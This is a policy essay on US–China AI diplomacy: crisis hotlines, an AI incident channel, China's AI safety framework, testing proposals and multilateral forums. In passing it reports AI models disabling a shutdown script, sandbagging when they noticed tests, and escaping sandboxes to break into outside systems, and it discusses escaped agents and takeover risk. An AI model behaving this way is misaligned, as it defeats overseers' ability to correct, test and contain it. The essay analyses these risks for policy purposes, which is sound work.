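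Routine contact has worked better. In late May 2026, the two militaries discussed air and sea safety in Hawaii under a 1998 agreement, according to Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026). But Beijing has often cut off contact to show displeasure, most clearly after Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended the hotline after the visit, while Elmgren and Koh write that it never formally suspended the defense line but left it unused.

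### The military memorandum

China announced a memorandum on military crisis communication on September 26, but the White House's list of summit results does not include it. United Daily News, citing the South China Morning Post, reported the next day that the Pentagon had not confirmed the memorandum. In its announcement, China did not say whether the memorandum would create a new hotline or which events would trigger its use.

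Sources described a more detailed plan to the South China Morning Post, whose report World Journal relayed. The plan would connect presidents, defense ministers and front-line commanders, including a direct line between the US Indo-Pacific Command and China's Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan. The heads of those two commands met in Canada in August, ending a two-year break in contact at that level.

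Officials from both militaries discussed crisis communication in Washington on November 2 and 3. Two weeks later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that Beijing was keen on the memorandum but that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about its scope. Americans usually complain that China is the side reluctant to talk. The two governments had not announced a signing by November 17, the day before the APEC summit opened in Shenzhen, according to Info7's *Estados Unidos y China negocian pacto ante crisis militares*. It is unclear whether they have signed it since.

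The memorandum could matter for AI even if it never mentions AI. If American troops were sent toward a Chinese ship because of another chatbot report, commanders would need to talk within minutes, and a civilian office for AI accidents would probably hear about it too late. But military lines have failed most often, so neither channel can replace the other.

### Proposals and objections

Elmgren and Koh would keep the AI channel small and civilian, with voluntary warnings limited to technical facts. The State Department would run the American side with help from CAISI, and China's Foreign Ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The model is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow have used since 1988 to exchange written notices about arms and missile launches. Those centers have worked even in very bad times, as in November 2024, when Russia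 used them to notify the United States shortly before it fired a new type of missile at Ukraine.

Written notices would suit the Chinese system better than calls, because the person on duty could accept a message without speaking for the government. If Austin had been able to send one in 2023, Wei would at least have received his explanation. If the rules required the recipient to acknowledge each message within an hour but allowed more time for a reply, Chinese leaders would have time to consult.

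The proposal's weakness is that it excludes blame. Elmgren and Koh would send "clearly adversarial" attacks to other channels and bar discussion of who was responsible for an incident. That would keep arguments about spying from taking over the channel. But nobody may know at first whether an intrusion is an accident, and a victim mainly wants to know who did it and why. A workable compromise would let either side ask whether an AI agent came from the other country without making an accusation.

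In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose adding a standing body modeled on the military maritime talks. It would agree on definitions and procedures, share information and review incidents afterward. Its subgroups would include industry representatives, which answers an objection from Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, who told The Straits Times that the plan left out the private sector. Companies hold the logs, so without their help the two governments could exchange questions through the channel but would have trouble answering them. However, a larger body would also hold more meetings that Beijing or Washington could cancel in a dispute.

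The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has worked on both the habit of communicating and the equipment for it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency. The institute's CATALINK project aims to build a resilient communications system for preventing conflicts or keeping them from escalating. Such a system would help if a cyberattack had cut ordinary lines, but not in a case like 2023, when the line worked and China declined to use it.

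Routine use of a hotline doesn't guarantee that it will work in a crisis. David Sedney, who negotiated the 2008 US–China military hotline for the Pentagon, told the Associated Press that Chinese staff answered test calls and accepted holiday greetings. But when Americans raised anything sensitive, he said, the staff promised to check with their leaders and then "nothing would happen."

Practice with real incidents would reveal more than test calls would. Washington could begin by sending Beijing a formal notice about the Hugging Face break-in, which is already public, and inviting questions. Beijing could do the same with an incident involving a Chinese model. The two governments would learn before an emergency how long a reply takes, who has to approve it, and which questions the other side refuses to answer.

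## Should the talks continue, and what should they aim at?

Two governments can run an incident channel while disagreeing about almost everything else. Talks about testing or limits require more agreement, because both sides must first recognize some of the same dangers.

### Do they fear the same things?

In Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegates treated American worries about losing control of AI as academic. Two years later Jake Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese were still "not as AGI-pilled" as Americans and had found talk of extreme risks abstract. Seth Center, who co-led the American delegation in Geneva, has seen more change. He said in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously, that China's leaders speak about them a little more openly, and that having several capable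 models has given China confidence.

The clearest sign of change is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on September 14. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. The preface warns that AI shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, and that people may lose the ability to predict or control where this leads. A boxed passage describes models that disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, and others that deliberately did worse when they noticed a test. It also mentions models that broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to raise their test scores, which matches the Hugging Face break-in.

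Beijing released the framework ten days before Xi's visit to the White House, so Washington may have been one of its intended audiences. But its concern about loss of control was not new. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) had already found that concern growing in the previous version. In the new version, Beijing also concedes an American point about open-weight models, that users can remove their safeguards and developers cannot update every copy.

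Other parts of the framework would be hard for an American delegation to accept. It makes innovation the "first priority" and lists foreign export controls among the inherent safety risks of AI, in the same group as faulty chips. So a Chinese negotiator who agreed to discuss only "AI safety risks" could still bring up chip controls. The Korean news site OhmyNews notes that the list also covers threats to official ideology, "cognitive warfare" and damage to cultural diversity, while American debates focus on how powerful models are. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, says in Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* that experts in the two countries largely agree on the risks but differ on "how risks are framed and prioritised".

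The American side has no single view either. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has named escaped agents as a subject for the talks, but the loudest American warnings about self-improvement come from companies and California. The two governments' fears overlap most on agents that escape control and on criminals who misuse models.

### Guidance, proposals and law

A government can identify a danger without requiring anyone to act on it, so the table separates measures that already bind companies from those that do not.

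| Measure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Framework 3.0 (China) | Asks developers to check safety during training | Guidance |
| Interim Measures for generative AI (China) | Let regulators inspect the training data and algorithms behind public services | Binding |
| Standard for the safety of AI agents (China) | Agents that act beyond human control | In draft; it would be mandatory |
| Evaluators inside laboratories (Dario Amodei of Anthropic) | Outsiders would test models while a company trains them | Proposal |
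| International technical standards (OpenAI) | Common measurements, including of self-improvement | Proposal; each government would decide whether to adopt them |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | A framework for independent safety verifiers and a register of AI auditors | Signed into law |
| Governor's recommendations of November 18 (California) | Mandatory independent testing during training, emergency shutdowns and a possible cap on self-improvement | Proposal |

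Of the proposals, Amodei's would give outsiders the most access to AI labs. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that an outside evaluator would have the same access as an employee during development and could check whether a model had crossed an agreed danger threshold. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have publicly backed the proposal, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), but the industry has not agreed on standards for these evaluations. California's plans, described in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), would make part of the proposal state law.

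China has not proposed evaluators inside its laboratories. Its binding rules apply when a company offers a service to the public. A Chinese laboratory that used an unreleased model to design the next one would apparently fall outside these rules until it offered the new model to customers. Zhao adds that publishing weights may not clearly count as offering a service. Neither country's national law covers self-improvement well, since it would happen inside a laboratory before any release.

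Guidance may still matter in China even though it is not binding. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, told the state broadcaster CCTV that regulators can use the framework as a yardstick when supervising companies (陈, 2026, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*). A company that ignores it takes a risk even if it breaks no law. American companies face little comparable risk when they reject a competitor's proposal.

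### The case against talking

In their Heritage Foundation paper, Harding and Smith warn of an "engagement trap". They argue that Beijing tells American leaders that good relations depend on Washington not competing too hard, and always has another summit on the calendar. American officials, in their account, then delay or soften measures against China to avoid spoiling the next meeting. Harding and Smith accept limited cooperation that serves American interests. They do not discuss AI safety talks specifically, but their argument applies to any series of meetings that Washington wants to keep going.

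The calendar for 2026 fits the warning, with Trump and Xi due to meet for the fourth time in December. But the Commerce Department restricted rented computing power three days before the Shenzhen summit, which is some evidence against it, because American officials afraid of spoiling the meeting would have waited until it was over.

In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel describes a related worry among China hawks that a government content with the status quo can use long negotiations to delay change. Kimmel, a former American diplomat now at the research organization GovAI, answers that disputes such as export controls already have economic channels and should stay in them. But He Lifeng and Bessent run the AI Dialogue alongside the trade talks, so the separation Kimmel relies on is weak. Moving the dialogue to other officials would do more to prevent such delay than canceling it.

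Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks, gives a milder warning. He wants Washington to negotiate, but with "clear-eyed expectations anchored to our own national interests". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most the relationship can bear, but that talks could still help both governments understand the risks, VOA reported.

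Refusing to talk would not slow either country's developers, and it would leave American officials guessing about the next escaped agent in a Chinese network, a drawback that the trap argument leaves out.

### Testing and extreme risks

Singer wants talks limited to extreme risks and how to test for them. He rejects trading chips for safety and considers a grand bargain on AI "neither realistic nor desirable". According to AI Safety China, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University also calls a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic, and suggests technical exchanges on evaluation, work on shared terms, and exercises in which the two countries act out an AI emergency together or in parallel.

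This approach asks neither government to give up an advantage, and it suits problems that neither has solved. At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested two such problems, which were how to test models that behave differently once they notice a test and how to build sandboxes (closed test environments) that models can't escape. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported the discussion. Sandboxes look like an especially good subject because a stronger sandbox mainly helps a laboratory contain its own models, whereas the questions in a hacking test can help someone train a model to hack better.

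Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing" at the same event. The two governments would start with incidents that are already public and decide what else to disclose as they went, rather than negotiate a list of duties first.

Kimmel's poll suggests how much such talks might achieve. Kimmel asked veterans of official US–China dialogues and participants in unofficial AI talks to rate twelve subjects by their value and by the chance that governments could make progress on them. Both groups considered the subjects valuable, but the veterans thought progress was more likely than not on only two: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The unofficial group was more hopeful about nearly every subject. When Kimmel combined the ratings for value and feasibility, chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, biosecurity controls on models, and the danger from non-state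 actors ranked near the top.

The veterans are probably better judges of diplomacy because they have watched more official talks fail, while the unofficial group may know more about AI. Their ratings are still opinions. Fixing open-source software together makes sense because banks and hospitals in both countries run much of the same code. But it would also remove flaws that both countries' spies might want to keep for their own use.

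The main objection to the narrow approach is that it may change very little. Engineers could exchange testing methods for years while their companies went on training whatever models they liked. Sheehan himself hopes only for something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition.

### Starting from nuclear weapons

Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, would build on the principle that the two presidents endorsed in Lima in 2024 by extending it to Britain, France and Russia, taking it to the United Nations and making it more precise. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic, so the two countries would have to agree on which uses to permit and which to forbid. They might, for example, allow software that schedules missile maintenance and forbid software that recommends a launch.

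This plan is attractive because both governments have already taken the hardest political step, and because nuclear risk was one of the two subjects that Kimmel's veterans thought feasible. Detailed red lines would also give officers rules to follow, which a general statement about human control does not.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University sets three conditions for any such expansion. She says cooperation must be reciprocal, and that China will not accept "being folded passively into" rules that Washington writes alone. Cooperation must also stay limited to a few high-risk subjects, and it must not exclude poorer countries. The first condition would be difficult for Washington, because an equal exchange would require giving China some access to closed American models.

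Her second and third conditions also conflict. Two governments might privately agree on a detailed rule about launch software. If Russia, France and dozens of countries without nuclear weapons joined, they would bring their own disputes, and the rule would probably become vaguer. Sun's plan would work best if Washington and Beijing agreed on the details before inviting others.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because a useful red line would require each side to explain some of what its software does now. Kimmel also observes that China appears to be racing toward nuclear parity with the United States instead of negotiating while it is behind. China may therefore be willing to repeat the Lima principle but not to describe its nuclear forces in the detail that Sun's plan calls for.

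### Limiting development

Some people think the danger is too close for gradual talks. Paul Christiano was head of safety at the US testing body CAISI from 2024 to 2026 and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In three lectures in November, published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he predicted that AI would begin to automate AI research within a year or two. He put the odds of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and he thinks an attempt could come as early as 2027. He would probably slow development now, until governments and companies have the security and rules they would need to slow it later, and he sees international coordination as part of the answer.

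Others have proposed specific agreements. In a scenario called Plan A, the two countries would declare their computing power and pause training by 2029. Alvin Wang Graylin, former China head of the technology company HTC, argues in *Beyond Rivalry* that they should give up the race and work together on advanced AI.

If Christiano is right about the speed, exchanging test methods will not be enough. The two governments needed months just to hold a first session. His 50-50 estimate is a personal judgment that nobody can check. But he has seen the evidence from inside the government and a leading company's oversight board, and his view goes against that company's commercial interest.

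Beijing is likely to see such proposals as containment. Kimmel expects Chinese officials to view Plan A as a covert way to hold back their country's rise. Amodei's September essay shows why: it combined slower development with blocking chip sales to China and restricting distillation. But Zhao notes that the Chinese Foreign Ministry, in its reply, criticized "threat narratives" and took no position on any particular way of slowing down. The ministry may have been keeping its options open.

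American opposition is plainer. Trump has said that the United States will not put on the brakes. Center says that if American companies slowed down alone, Beijing might let the United States "wrestle with the dilemmas of AI" while Chinese companies sold their models around the world. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the Brookings event that arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations require. Even if both leaders wanted limits on training, it would still be difficult to check that they were being kept.

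A conditional version avoids some of these problems. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose first defining the point at which automated AI research becomes severely dangerous. Governments would encourage developers who passed that point to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. The group is not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, so it recommends steps that would help either way, such as developing verification technology.

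They also want the United States to lengthen its lead to gain time and leverage in negotiations. This is the weakest diplomatic part of their plan. A longer lead would give Washington more to offer, but the chip restrictions that produce it would strengthen Beijing's belief that the United States is using safety as an excuse to stay ahead.

### What would each side learn about the other?

Some former American officials defend the talks on different grounds. Jeannette Chu, the export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argues that talking shows Washington where China is going with AI and what its "successes and failures" are. Without that contact, she said in July, Americans could not understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

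Talks are better suited to learning what Chinese officials want, what they mean by a word such as "safety" and which agencies can block a decision. The Americans learned some of this in Geneva, though what they learned was disappointing. Talks are a poor way to learn about Chinese technology. CAISI learned far more about Kimi K3 by testing it than any trade official could have told Bessent, and Chinese delegates are unlikely to volunteer a secret weakness.

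China would learn similar things about Washington, but it needs the talks less for this because American officials argue in public and companies publish long reports on their models. China would gain more than the United States from technical hints. If American delegates kept raising one kind of biological misuse, Chinese experts could infer that an unreleased American model had shown skill at it, and knowing what is possible saves time for a developer that is behind. An American delegate who heard the same hint from the Chinese side would probably know it already from American models.

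The United States would therefore learn more about intentions, and China would gain more from any slip about technology. Chu's argument is a fair answer to those who see no benefit in talking, but it is a bad reason to give publicly for the talks, because Chinese officials will say less if they read that the Americans have come to find weaknesses to exploit.

Some of this knowledge helps both sides, since officials who understand how the other country's laboratories lose control of AI agents are less likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

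### Facts and values

Several of these disagreements are about facts. Christiano's case depends on how soon AI can do AI research, which may become clear within two years. Whether China can catch up is also a factual question, though the measurements conflict. Bloomberg Intelligence, cited by China Daily, found that top Chinese models trailed American ones by only about 3 percent on benchmark scores in early October, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. CAISI, however, had seen the gap widen in the spring.

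China's beliefs about how far behind it is may matter more than which measurement is right. McGuire notes that China is close enough to think it can catch up, and a government that expects to catch up has little reason to accept a freeze now.

How seriously Beijing takes safety is also partly a factual question. If a Chinese company delayed a model because it had failed a safety test, that would be better evidence than a fourth edition of the framework. It would not answer Harding and Smith's objection, though, which is to what Washington gives up in return for meetings.

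The remaining differences are about values and strategy, so testing AI models will not resolve them. Two people can accept the same estimates of danger and still disagree on whether a Chinese lead would be worse than a higher risk of an accident that hurts everyone. They can also disagree on whether Washington should use its lead to bargain or keep it whatever the consequences.

Narrow talks on testing, escaped agents and misuse are worth having whether AI advances quickly or slowly and whether or not China catches up, as long as the United States does not make concessions on chips to get them. A separate group that includes military officers could later negotiate more precise rules for nuclear command. The case for negotiating limits on AI development depends much more on the answers to these questions. For now, the two governments could have their scientists work on how to verify such limits,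 which would not commit either side to a pause.

### The United Nations, the G20 and Manchester

China says the United Nations should have the main role in governing AI. On September 15, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "no single country or enterprise" could find effective solutions alone, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres does not seem to regard bilateral talks as competition. He had already urged the two countries to talk when they agreed on the incident channel, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026). The obstacle to a larger UN role is Washington, where Trump opposes any "globalist" regulation.

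The two governments have found it easier to agree in the Group of 20. In September, all its members endorsed the Carolina Principles, an American text that recommends separate rules for each industry and advises against new regulatory bodies for AI. Eastland reported in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* that China and Russia joined in, and that the leaders were due to adopt the text formally in December. China's support for these non-binding principles is hard to reconcile with its wish for a strong global framework, and suggests that Beijing will sign a general text that commits it to nothing.

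Britain wants something more demanding when it takes over the G20 presidency for 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). His model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups agreed on principles that each country then implemented itself (ABC Color, *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU*, 2026). That might suit Washington better than a UN body, because American officials would still write the American rules. Britain is delaying its own AI law until it has sought an international agreement (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026), so if the compact failed, it would have neither an agreement nor a law.

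Beijing has reason to question Burnham's description of Britain as an "honest broker". In the same week in September, he announced a partnership with the US Department of War on military AI (The Business Times, *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*). The compact needs the agreement of both Washington and Beijing. A person familiar with the British discussions told Politico, as relayed by the Greek site Enikos, that Britain might have to build something like a "coalition of the willing". Such a coalition could set standards for its members, but most of the models it worried about would come from the US and China, which would not have joined.

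Wider forums could also produce rival sets of standards. OpenAI wants to develop its international standards through a network of AI safety institutes and lists bodies in ten countries, none of them China. TC260, in its framework, instead favors the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing promotes. If the two groups wrote separate tests, American and Chinese officials would have even more trouble comparing results.

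Neither the UN nor the G20 could replace the bilateral talks. Washington and Beijing will not discuss nuclear command in front of twenty governments, and a warning about an escaped agent has to reach one capital quickly. But an agent can break into systems in a third country, as OpenAI's did in Australia, and a channel between two governments does not help the victim. A wider agreement on reporting incidents would cover such cases. It would also remain in place if Beijing suspended the AI Dialogue in a crisis over Taiwan, as it has suspended other talks.
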